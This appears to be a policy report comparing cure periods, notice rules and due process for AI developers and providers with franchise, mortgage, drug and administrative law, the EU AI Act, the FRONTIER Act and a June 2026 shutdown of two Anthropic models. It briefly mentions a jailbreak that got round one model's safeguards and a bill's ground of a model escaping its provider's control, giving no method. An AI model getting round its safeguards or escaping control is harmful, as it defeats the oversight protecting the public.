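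A rejection can also be final. OpenAI told the recruiter that it would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". This makes sense for an abuser who would otherwise appeal endlessly, but it makes an early mistake very hard to correct. Under the US mortgage rules, staff who did not make the original decision must review a borrower's appeal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises this on its appeal page.

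Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells customers to appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. It warns that replies are taking longer than normal and gives no deadline for them. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. This could help a business in which one employee or one stolen key caused the problem.

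Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts without contacting the company, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI's support team instead told rvarella to request a copy of the data through a separate privacy website. A business that needs its files to finish a customer's project may not be able to wait for that copy.

Developers usually keep their own code elsewhere, but they can use a model they have fine-tuned on a provider's computers only while they have access to it. Neither company explains on its appeal page whether it keeps such a model during an appeal. If the provider deletes the model, a developer who wins the appeal has to pay to train it again. The provider could instead keep the model locked until the appeal ends, so that a suspected abuser could not use it.

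## Franchise termination law: a cure period without equity

A franchisee runs its own business under another company's brand and pays that company, the franchisor, for the licence. The owner of a Burger King restaurant may own the ovens and the lease but owns no part of the Burger King name, just as a developer owns no part of the model it licenses. *Good-Cause Statutes Revisited* (Ayal and Benoliel, 2015) counts 17 US states that require a franchisor to have good cause before it ends a franchise. Many of them also require notice and a chance to cure. A right to cure therefore doesn't require anything like a homeowner's equity. These laws mainly protect the money a franchisee has put into a business that it can run only with the franchisor's permission.

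### California and Wisconsin

The California Franchise Relations Act lets a franchisor end a franchise early only for good cause. This normally means the franchisee has not substantially complied with the contract and has not fixed the problem after a warning. The franchisor must give at least 60 days' notice. The franchisee gets at least 60 days to cure, and no more than 75 unless both sides agree to extend the time, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 20020* (2026).

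The next section of the code, in Counsel Stack's *California § 20021*, shortens or removes the cure period in some cases. A franchisee has five days to pay overdue fees after written notice, and ten days to correct a breach of the law, such as a health or labour rule. The franchisor may terminate at once, with no chance to cure, if the franchisee:

- becomes insolvent or abandons the business;
- commits a crime relevant to the franchise and is convicted;
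- repeats a failure that it has already cured once;
- seriously damages the reputation of the brand; or
- runs the business in a way that the franchisor reasonably determines will cause "imminent danger to public health or safety".

The last ground is much narrower than the suspension clauses in AI model contracts, which usually cover any suspected violation. But the reputation ground is broad, and a franchisor could try to apply it to many ordinary failures.

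The Wisconsin Fair Dealership Law gives more time. A supplier must give 90 days' written notice stating all of its reasons. The dealer has 60 days to fix the problem, and doing so voids the notice. If the problem is unpaid money, the dealer has ten days to pay. The law drops the notice requirement only for insolvency, bankruptcy and similar transfers to creditors, so it has no exception for danger. That omission might be tolerable for farm machinery dealers, but it would be a serious mistake in a law on AI models, because an attacker can do great damage with a model within hours.

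Other states have tried compromises. The International Franchise Association's *State Franchise Notice Requirements* (2026) says Rhode Island allows as little as 24 hours to cure a violation of health or safety law. Washington generally allows 30 days, but a franchisee that can't fix the violation in that time keeps its franchise if it has started substantial work and continues it. Washington's rule would suit a developer that needs two months to rebuild its system for checking users. Missouri and Mississippi require 90 days' notice and no cure period, which gives the franchisee time to prepare, much as OpenAI's notice did for Cursor.

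These laws treat missed payments in the opposite way from home mortgage law, which gives the borrower the most time to find money. The difference makes sense if the aim is to stop a franchisor from taking a working business from its owner, because a franchisee that cannot pay its bills may be about to lose the business anyway.

### How these rules would change a model contract

The main gap in a developer's right to cure is that a provider such as Anthropic can still end the contract without cause. A good-cause rule would close this gap. Wisconsin law, for example, requires a supplier to prove good cause for termination, and a contract cannot waive this protection.

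Wisconsin's rule also covers a "substantial change in competitive circumstances", so a supplier cannot avoid it by keeping the contract in force but making it worthless. One court applied the phrase to a change in credit terms. If the law applied to AI providers, a deep cut in capacity like the one Windsurf faced, or a refusal to supply new models, might qualify.

Suppliers can still change their business. In 1982 a federal court held that the good-cause rule did not apply when Massey-Ferguson, a farm equipment maker, withdrew from a product market over a large area without singling out any dealer. The company still had to give 90 days' notice. But Walgreen broke the law when it ended its agreements with all the independent pharmacies in the state without good cause. A provider that retired an old model for everyone would be closer to Massey-Ferguson. One that stopped supplying outside coding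 companies while selling its own coding tool would be closer to Walgreen.

Dealers also have a better chance of getting a court to restore supply. Wisconsin courts presume that a violation irreparably harms the dealer unless the supplier produces evidence to the contrary. Parler had no such presumption when it sued AWS. A dealer must still show that the supplier probably broke the law, and may also have to arbitrate. In 1992, a Wisconsin appeals court held that federal law required the court to enforce an arbitration clause even though the clause did not guarantee the state's remedies. Anthropic's terms send disputes to arbitration, so a state law for developers could run into the same problem.

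Few developers would qualify as dealers today. The law covers businesses that have the right to sell a supplier's goods or services or to use its trade name, and that share a continuing financial interest with it. A developer usually sells its own product under its own name. It could argue that it is distributing the model's service, but it would still have to show the shared interest. In the decisions summarised in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Dealership Practices*, courts look for a business that earns a large share of its revenue from the supplier's products or has made sizeable investments specific to them. Lost future profits are not enough, and courts have also refused protection where the dealer's money was refundable or it had invested only in goodwill.

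### Why a specialised investment needs protection

Suppose a restaurant owner spends $500,000 on a building, signs and kitchen equipment designed for one chain. The remaining years of trading are worth $500,000 to the owner, just enough to justify the cost. If the chain ended the franchise, the owner could sell the equipment for $150,000. The owner could have refused extra fees before spending the money, but would now do better to pay up to $350,000 in extra fees than to leave.

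Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can harm the supplier too, because people who expect such treatment won't invest. Ayal and Benoliel describe three ways a franchisor could exploit a power to terminate at will. The franchisor could force the franchisee to accept worse terms, resell a profitable outlet for a higher fee, or take over the outlet itself. A model provider that sells its own applications is similarly tempted to take over a successful developer's market.

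A franchisor known for doing this would struggle to find new franchisees, which gives it some reason to refrain. That reason may be weaker for AI providers because developers have few to choose from, but competition among providers makes it easier for a developer to leave.

### Why a supplier needs the power to leave

Opponents of these laws worry more about bad franchisees. A motorway restaurant serves many people who will never return, so the franchisee can save money on cleaning and staff without losing many customers. Travellers blame the chain, and its other restaurants lose business. Writing every standard into a contract is difficult, so the threat of losing the franchise helps keep quality up.

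Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein (2006), in *The Effect of Contract Regulation*, set out this argument with three quantities. *W* is the value of the future profits a franchisee expects if it keeps the outlet, *F* is what it could gain by cheating on quality, and *X* is what the outlet would be worth if the franchisor ran it. The franchisee behaves as long as *W* is greater than *F*. The franchisor prefers to franchise the outlet if:

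*X* < *W* − *F*

For example, if *W* is $300,000, *F* is $50,000 and *X* is $200,000, franchising is better because *W* − *F* is $250,000, which is more than *X*. If a termination law lets a bad franchisee stay longer and raises *F* to $120,000, *W* − *F* falls to $180,000, and the franchisor will run the outlet itself. If the outlet would lose money under the franchisor's own management and *F* rises above *W*, nobody opens it.

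Developers have less opportunity than franchisees to exploit another company's brand, because their customers mostly see the developer's name and can cancel a subscription if the product is bad. But a developer can save money by not checking who uses its product, and leave the provider and the public to deal with any misuse. If a cure right prevents a provider from responding quickly, the provider may accept fewer developers or keep its best models for its own applications, which would reduce the access the right is meant to protect.

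### Evidence from franchise laws

The best-known early study, by James Brickley, Frederick Dark and Michael Weisbach (1991), compared states with and without termination laws. In businesses with many passing customers, such as restaurants, hotels and car rental, the laws were associated with a 2% to 5% fall in the fraction of outlets run by franchisees. California's law was also associated with an average 6.4% drop in the share prices of franchise companies operating there. It isn't possible to tell from share prices alone whether franchisors lost value because the law made their businesses less efficient or because it moved money to existing franchisees. Klick and colleagues also criticise the study for comparing states at a single point in time, since the states may have differed in other ways.

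Their own study used Iowa's 1992 law, which included a right to cure and was widely considered the harshest on franchisors. They followed Burger King, Dunkin' Donuts, Domino's and KFC from 1989 to 1995 and compared changes in Iowa with changes elsewhere. They reported that the law reduced the chains' franchised restaurants per person by about 37% and their total restaurants by 24%, even though the chains opened more company-owned ones. These percentages are unconverted results from a logarithmic model. The exact conversions are about 31% and 21%, which are still very large falls. Franchising by these chains kept growing in Iowa in absolute terms, but more slowly than in other states.

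A result from one state could reflect something else that happened there, so Klick and colleagues also studied employment from 1969 to 2000, when many states passed franchise termination laws. They estimated that the laws reduced the share of workers in franchise-heavy industries by about 6%, relative to industries with little franchising. A right to cure was associated with a further fall of 0.08 percentage points in each industry's share of the workforce, or nearly 4% of the jobs in an average franchise-heavy industry. However, that estimate was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for correlation between years within each state. So there is some evidence that termination laws reduce franchising, but much weaker evidence that a right to cure does so by itself.

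The effect also depends on whether companies can avoid the law. Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein (2009), in *Federalism, Variation, and State Regulation of Franchise Termination*, found negligible effects where the parties could contract around the law. Their later article, *The Effect of Contract Regulation on Franchising*, contrasts Iowa with Washington, D.C., where companies could choose another state's law and the restriction made little systematic difference. This is a problem for supporters of cure rights, because a law that a provider can avoid in its standard terms imposes little burden but probably protects few developers.

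The more recent *Franchise Contract Regulations and Local Market Structure* (Murry and Newberry, 2021) found smaller effects than the Iowa study. It used the locations of McDonald's, Subway, Burger King, Wendy's and Taco Bell outlets in 2012. The average chain had 8% fewer outlets in counties with termination laws. After accounting for competition among the chains, Murry and Newberry estimated that introducing such a law would reduce outlets per person by nearly 5% in the average county. They had only one year of data, so unmeasured differences between states could explain part of the estimated reduction. Their theoretical model assumes that a regulated franchisor can never replace a poor operator before the second contract period, which is stricter than the real laws.

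Having fewer outlets could be acceptable if the remaining franchisees invested more or ran better businesses. Murry and Newberry could not test this, but Ayal and Benoliel tested part of it. They compared customer ratings of 3,442 franchised hotels and found no significant difference in quality between states that required good cause for termination and states that allowed termination at will. Hotels have many one-time guests, so a rise in cheating by franchisees should have been easy to see. But the study covers only hotels that opened, and franchisors may have chosen their franchisees more carefully in the stricter states. Online reviews may also discourage bad service now, which they could not do when most of the laws were passed.

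Franchisees appear to pay for some of their legal protection through larger initial investments. *Bonding Through Investments* (Sertsios, 2015) treats a franchisee's initial investment as a kind of bond, which the franchisee loses if the franchisor terminates for bad behaviour. A weaker threat of termination gives the franchisor a reason to ask for a larger bond. A working-paper version covering 279 franchisors found that required investments rose by an extra 2% for franchisors based in states that passed laws restricting termination. AI providers might similarly ask developers for larger deposits or minimum spending commitments, which would be hardest on small startups.

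### What a developer loses

A developer can also invest in work that is useful only with one supplier, but it can usually salvage more of that investment than a restaurant owner can.

| Investment | After a cut-off | If the developer switches models |
|---|---|---|
| Integration work | The developer keeps its code, instructions and tests | Most code still works, but instructions written for one model may need changes |
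| Tuned model | The provider keeps the model on its computers, and the developer can't use it | The developer can train another model if it kept its examples |
| Prepaid credit | The developer may be unable to spend it | Switching doesn't help, so the developer needs a refund |
| Stored data | The developer may lose access to files and past conversations | An exported copy may work with the new supplier |
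| Customers | Some leave if the product stops or gets worse | Most may stay if the change is quick and the new model is good enough |

For example, suppose a company that sells a tool for checking contracts has spent $240,000: $120,000 on software that works with any model, $60,000 on instructions and tests, $40,000 on a tuned model, and $20,000 on credit it hasn't used. The tuned model's cost includes $30,000 for lawyers to write examples, which the company has kept, and $10,000 for training. If the company switched models, it would lose the training, the unused credit and half the work on instructions and tests. That would cost it $60,000, a quarter of its investment, or $40,000 if the credit were refunded.

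The restaurant owner lost $350,000 of $500,000, or 70%. A former franchisee may also be unable to use what it has learned. *The Balance of Power in Franchising* (Atz, Eliason and colleagues, 2026) examined contracts from 4,500 chains between 2009 and 2024 and found that bans on competing after the franchise ends had become nearly universal. A suspended developer, by contrast, can normally start using a rival model the next day and keep its own brand.

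Downtime during the switch may cost the developer more than the wasted work. If the contract-checking company earns $100,000 a month and is offline for two weeks, it could lose about $50,000 in sales even if every customer comes back. With 60 days' notice, it could avoid most of that loss. For a developer like this, notice is probably worth more than a right to cure.

The position is different for a developer whose product relies on something only one provider offers, such as a specialised cybersecurity model. Similarly, a medical company might have to repeat months of safety tests before switching models. These developers have the best claim to a franchise-style right to cure, because notice alone would not save their products.

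Wisconsin also lets a dealer recover part of its loss when a supplier ends the dealership, by making the supplier buy back unsold branded stock at its fair wholesale value. This applies whether or not the termination was justified. A provider could likewise refund a developer's unused credit after any termination, unless the money was stolen or the developer owes it for other charges. The refund would not extend a dangerous user's access to the model.

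## What statutes require before a licence is suspended or a model withdrawn

Franchise laws protect one business from another, while the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the general rule for when a US government agency wants to take away a permission it has granted. The act governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and it gives most licence holders a warning and a chance to comply before the agency starts proceedings against them. This is the nearest equivalent in federal public law to the notice and cure period in a home mortgage.

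### Notice and a chance to comply

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code requires an agency to do two things before it starts proceedings to suspend, withdraw or revoke a licence. It must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance" with the law.

The act defines a licence as almost any form of permission from an agency, including permits, certificates and registrations. A private company's permission doesn't count, so a developer can't use section 558(c) against Anthropic or OpenAI. The section also doesn't protect a provider's freedom to release a model, because no federal statute requires a licence for that. Congress also exempted export controls from the section, and the government used those controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

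Under section 558(c), the notice has to describe what the licence holder did, so an email as vague as some of OpenAI's ban notices would not be enough. The notice also has to come before the agency starts proceedings. In *Anchustegui v. Department of Agriculture* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled against the Forest Service over a rancher's grazing permit because the agency's first written warning had also opened the case against the rancher.

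The words "demonstrate or achieve" in section 558(c) cover both an appeal and a cure, but the section sets no minimum time for either. *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, a regulation of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), gives holders of explosives licences 15 days from receiving the notice, half the usual mortgage period.

An agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful, but federal courts disagree about what counts as wilful. In *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), one appeals court held that careless disregard of the rules was enough, even without a bad motive. Another court in 1965 required something closer to gross neglect of a known duty. Under either definition, a holder that repeats the same conduct after a warning will find it hard to deny wilfulness. In practice, section 558(c) therefore often gives a holder one chance to correct its conduct, much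 as California's franchise law and version 3 of the GPL do.

An agency can also act without warning when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The NRC, which regulates nuclear materials, has the same exception in its own rules. Health and safety are fairly clear, but an agency could describe almost anything as in the public interest. ATF's *§ 771.35 Opportunity for compliance* limits this risk a little by requiring the official who relies on either exception to give supporting reasons, which a court can check later. A provider that bans a developer without warning could easily keep the same kind of record.

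### The drug agency's immediate suspension orders

Pharmacies, doctors and wholesalers that handle controlled drugs such as oxycodone must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA ordinarily starts a case against a registrant with an order to show cause, which states the legal basis for the case and sets a hearing at least 30 days away. Before the hearing, the registrant can submit a plan to correct the problem, and the DEA must then decide whether to drop or postpone the case.

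*21 U.S.C. § 824*(d) lets the DEA suspend a registration as soon as it starts the case, without waiting for a hearing or a corrective action plan, if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. Such a danger exists when the registrant's failure to guard against drugs reaching the illegal market, or to meet another legal duty, creates a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that someone will die, suffer serious injury or abuse a drug unless the DEA suspends the registration at once.

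Suppose DEA investigators find that a pharmacy has filled hundreds of oxycodone prescriptions from a clinic that no longer exists. The agency could serve the order to show cause and the suspension together, and the pharmacy would have to stop dispensing controlled drugs that day. The pharmacy could ask for an early hearing, which DEA rules require as soon as reasonably possible but with no fixed deadline. The suspension continues until all the proceedings end, including any court review, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it. A small pharmacy might go out of business before then, even if it eventually won.

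A related rule for sellers of certain chemical products, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the DEA to state its findings about the danger in the suspension order. The seller then hands over its stock or puts it under seal. Sealing the stock removes the danger while preserving what the seller might later get back. Locking a banned developer's fine-tuned model would do the same.

Congress added the controversial definition of imminent danger in 2016. The following year, John Mulrooney, then the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued that the definition had made it almost impossible for the agency to suspend a drug company immediately, because it could rarely show that a wholesaler's lapse would soon lead to a particular death or overdose. The same problem could arise with AI, because a provider's weak safeguards may be clearly dangerous even when no one can prove that an attack is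 about to happen.

The DEA used the power repeatedly against the drug wholesaler Cardinal Health. According to the court in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder*, the agency suspended three of the company's facilities within ten days in late 2007, including one in Lakeland, Florida. Cardinal got its registrations back through a settlement in which it promised to improve its controls. It is much harder to verify that a company has improved its controls than that a borrower has made a missed mortgage payment. The DEA evidently concluded that Cardinal had not kept its promise, because in 2012 it suspended Lakeland again over oxycodone sales, and the court refused to block the order.

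Other drug rules give the company a firmer timetable. PolicyRisk summarises a power to order a company to stop distributing a drug. The government must let the company talk to the agency before issuing the order and offer an informal hearing within ten days after it. The government may not stop sales or order a recall if that would be more dangerous than leaving the drug in use. Withdrawing an AI model that hospitals rely on could also be more dangerous than leaving it in use.

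*21 C.F.R. § 2.5 Imminent hazard to the public health* may offer the most useful definition of an emergency. Under it, a hazard is imminent if it needs immediate correction and should not continue while a hearing takes place. The test therefore depends on urgency as well as severity. A regulator could usually hold a hearing before acting on a developer's late safety report, but not before acting on a hacking attack in progress.

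### When a hearing can follow a suspension

The constitutional requirement of due process also limits these powers, because courts treat many licences as the holder's property if the holder can lose them only for cause. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what process is due. A court weighs:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk; and
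- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The agency had told him why it thought he could work again and let him reply in writing, and he could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. The court held that this was enough. Eligibility depended largely on medical reports, which an official could assess on paper, and holding a hearing before stopping anyone's payments would have been expensive.

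Judge Richard Posner later treated the test as a comparison of costs and benefits. For example, if a mistaken suspension would cost a business $500,000, and a hearing beforehand would reduce the chance of a mistake from 10% to 4%, the hearing would save $30,000 on average (6% of $500,000). It would be worth holding if it cost $10,000. But if waiting two weeks for the hearing also carried a 1% chance of a $10 million accident, the wait would add an average loss of $100,000, and the hearing should come after the suspension. Courts rarely have figures like these, but even a small risk of a very large harm can justify suspending first.

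A state that suspends a licence before holding a hearing must hold one soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended the racehorse trainer John Barchi's licence for 15 days after a post-race drug test found a stimulant in one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could do this without a prior hearing, because the test gave it good grounds and it had a strong interest in honest racing. But state law set no date for a hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide. The court held that this violated due process, because Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered whether it was fair.

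In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a much longer wait. A federal banking agency had suspended James Mallen, a bank president, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. By law, the agency had to hold a hearing within 30 days of a request and decide within another 60. The Court considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the agency needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. It gave the indictment great weight because an independent body had already found probable cause.

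These cases protect a provider better than they protect the developers that depend on it. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, and many elderly residents faced a move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A court would probably rule the same way on a developer whose product stopped working because the government had blocked its provider's model.

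### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union also lets companies release general-purpose models without a licence. But under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about one. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

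A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before making a request, the Commission may hold what the act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, if an evaluation found that a model gives dangerous help with viruses, the provider might offer to block those answers for everyone except approved laboratories. If the Commission accepted, the model could stay on the market, and developers working outside biology would notice no change.

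This resembles a cure, but the provider has no right to it, because the Commission decides whether to hold a dialogue and whether to accept the offer. Article 94 gives firmer protection, using a procedure from the EU's general rules on product safety. The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it takes a measure, and it must state its exact grounds. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

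The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories to its voluntary code of practice are following it. Signatories therefore have a fairly good idea of what the Commission would accept as a fix.

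Article 93 does not require the Commission or the provider to warn developers, so a developer might first learn of a withdrawal when its requests start to fail.

### EU notice rules for business customers

The EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business users would suit developers well if it applied to them. A platform that ends a business's account must normally give 30 days' notice and its reasons. It can give less notice if the law requires it to act sooner or if the business has repeatedly broken the terms. A platform that suspends an account must give its reasons by the time the suspension starts. The business can contest the facts through the platform's complaints process, and if the platform reverses its decision, it must restore the account and the data without undue delay.

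However, the regulation covers services that connect businesses with consumers, such as Amazon's marketplace or an app store. A provider that sells API access does not connect the developer with consumers, so the regulation almost certainly does not apply. A developer that offers an app to consumers inside a chatbot's app directory would have a better argument that it does. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so the protection may not last.

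The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain why they have suspended an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. The Act generally doesn't require advance notice, and it is unclear whether a model API counts as hosting.

Article 13 of the Data Act addresses termination at short notice more directly than the Act's cloud-switching rules, which offered Cursor's customers no clear protection. If one business imposes a contract on another, a term that lets the first business terminate at unreasonably short notice is presumed unfair, unless there are serious grounds for terminating. A court must consider whether the other business could reasonably switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose. That would be a sensible test for model contracts, but Article 13 covers only terms about data access and use, so a contract for a model's answers may fall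 outside it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill calls a company that trains a large model a "frontier developer", which this report calls a provider.

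Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in one of several ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its provider's control.

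The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the provider and give it a chance to respond and cure the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can act at once but must explain why in writing and promptly offer a chance to cure afterwards. The bill sets no minimum cure period, so the Secretary could in principle give a provider only a few hours.

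Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The provider has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and let the provider see the information behind it. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

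The provider would get a decision within 30 days of asking, much sooner than Mallen could expect. But Mallen was suspended after a grand jury indicted him, while the Secretary could issue this order even if no outside body had examined the model. The bill would create licensed evaluators, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Such a report could serve a purpose similar to the indictment's, but the Secretary could issue the order without one.

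The bill most resembles mortgage reinstatement in its rules for getting access back. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the provider meets those conditions or the risk has otherwise passed, and must decide an application to lift it within 14 days. The Secretary therefore couldn't keep a provider waiting for months after it fixed the problem, at least if both agreed that the fix had worked.

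A provider could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had made a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order might therefore last up to 45 days without ordinary court review. Once the order was final, a federal court in Washington, D.C. could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Developers would get few of these protections. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a developer might have no official explanation for the first 45 days. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model. The bill lets the Secretary restrict only certain users or uses, or make an order depend on whether particular safeguards are in place, which could spare many developers. But it doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work.

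### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The scale of harm in the bill is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The judge would sit in Washington, D.C. (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

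| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | A preliminary case for the first order, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk, which the court judges for itself |
| Chance to respond | Notice and a chance to cure, before the order if time allows | The court case |
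| Route back | The Secretary must lift the order once the provider meets its conditions | The provider can ask the court to change or end its order |

The last entry in the table reflects ordinary federal practice, since courts can change an injunction when circumstances change. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Stanciuc and Hashim, 2026) does not describe a cure period in the draft. A provider could still tell the judge that it had fixed the problem, and if the judge believed it, there would be little reason to block the model.

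Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the provider, its users and the public. Nothing else in either proposal requires anyone to consider how a shutdown affects developers and their customers. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would surely consider that anyway, but a law that mentions only the harm from blocking could make a block harder to get.

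### Whether the government should act before a court does

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give companies "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft that he and Lori Trahan released in June. A review, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, calls that version the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

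Labour unions and consumer advocates objected that the June draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI companies to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

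Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defends the court requirement as protection against abuse. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls the power to halt a model substantial and says a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can when a workplace is unsafe. Under US workplace-safety law, the government asks a judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first notifying the employer.

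Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong comparison, because an unsafe workplace can injure only a limited number of people, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should therefore be able to take the model down before any dispute is settled. He would still prefer a formal procedure with a quick court challenge to the improvised one the government used in June. Another worry is that the provider would choose the evaluator the government relies on for information. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits, because the draft lets them certify themselves.

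The standard of proof matters more than speed, since a judge can issue an emergency order within hours. Commerce officials who had good reason to worry but could not yet prove that harm was imminent might lose in court under Anthropic's draft, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they could restrict the model for up to 45 days while they investigated. But an administration could also use that power, on weak evidence, to hurt a company it disliked. A provisional order that lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it would reduce both risks.

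It is also unclear how much either proposal would limit the government's other powers. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would leave export controls and other national-security powers in place. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign nationals, might still be able to act without notice or a chance to cure.

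After several days of criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft's wording on state laws and was open to discussing how a model could be blocked. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

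## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreign nationals. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone within hours, and most customers could not use them again until July.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only through a programme called Glasswing, which let trusted organisations use it to defend computer systems.

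Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

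The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, starting early that day. Fortune also reported the 90 minutes, but its source was familiar with Anthropic, so the figure comes only from the company's side. By that account, the government set the deadline by phone, and it passed hours before the formal order.

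Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required the company to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to both models, though Anthropic's other models kept working.

The shutdown also affected people who were trying to make software safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Two days after the order, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

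### The security case and Anthropic's reply

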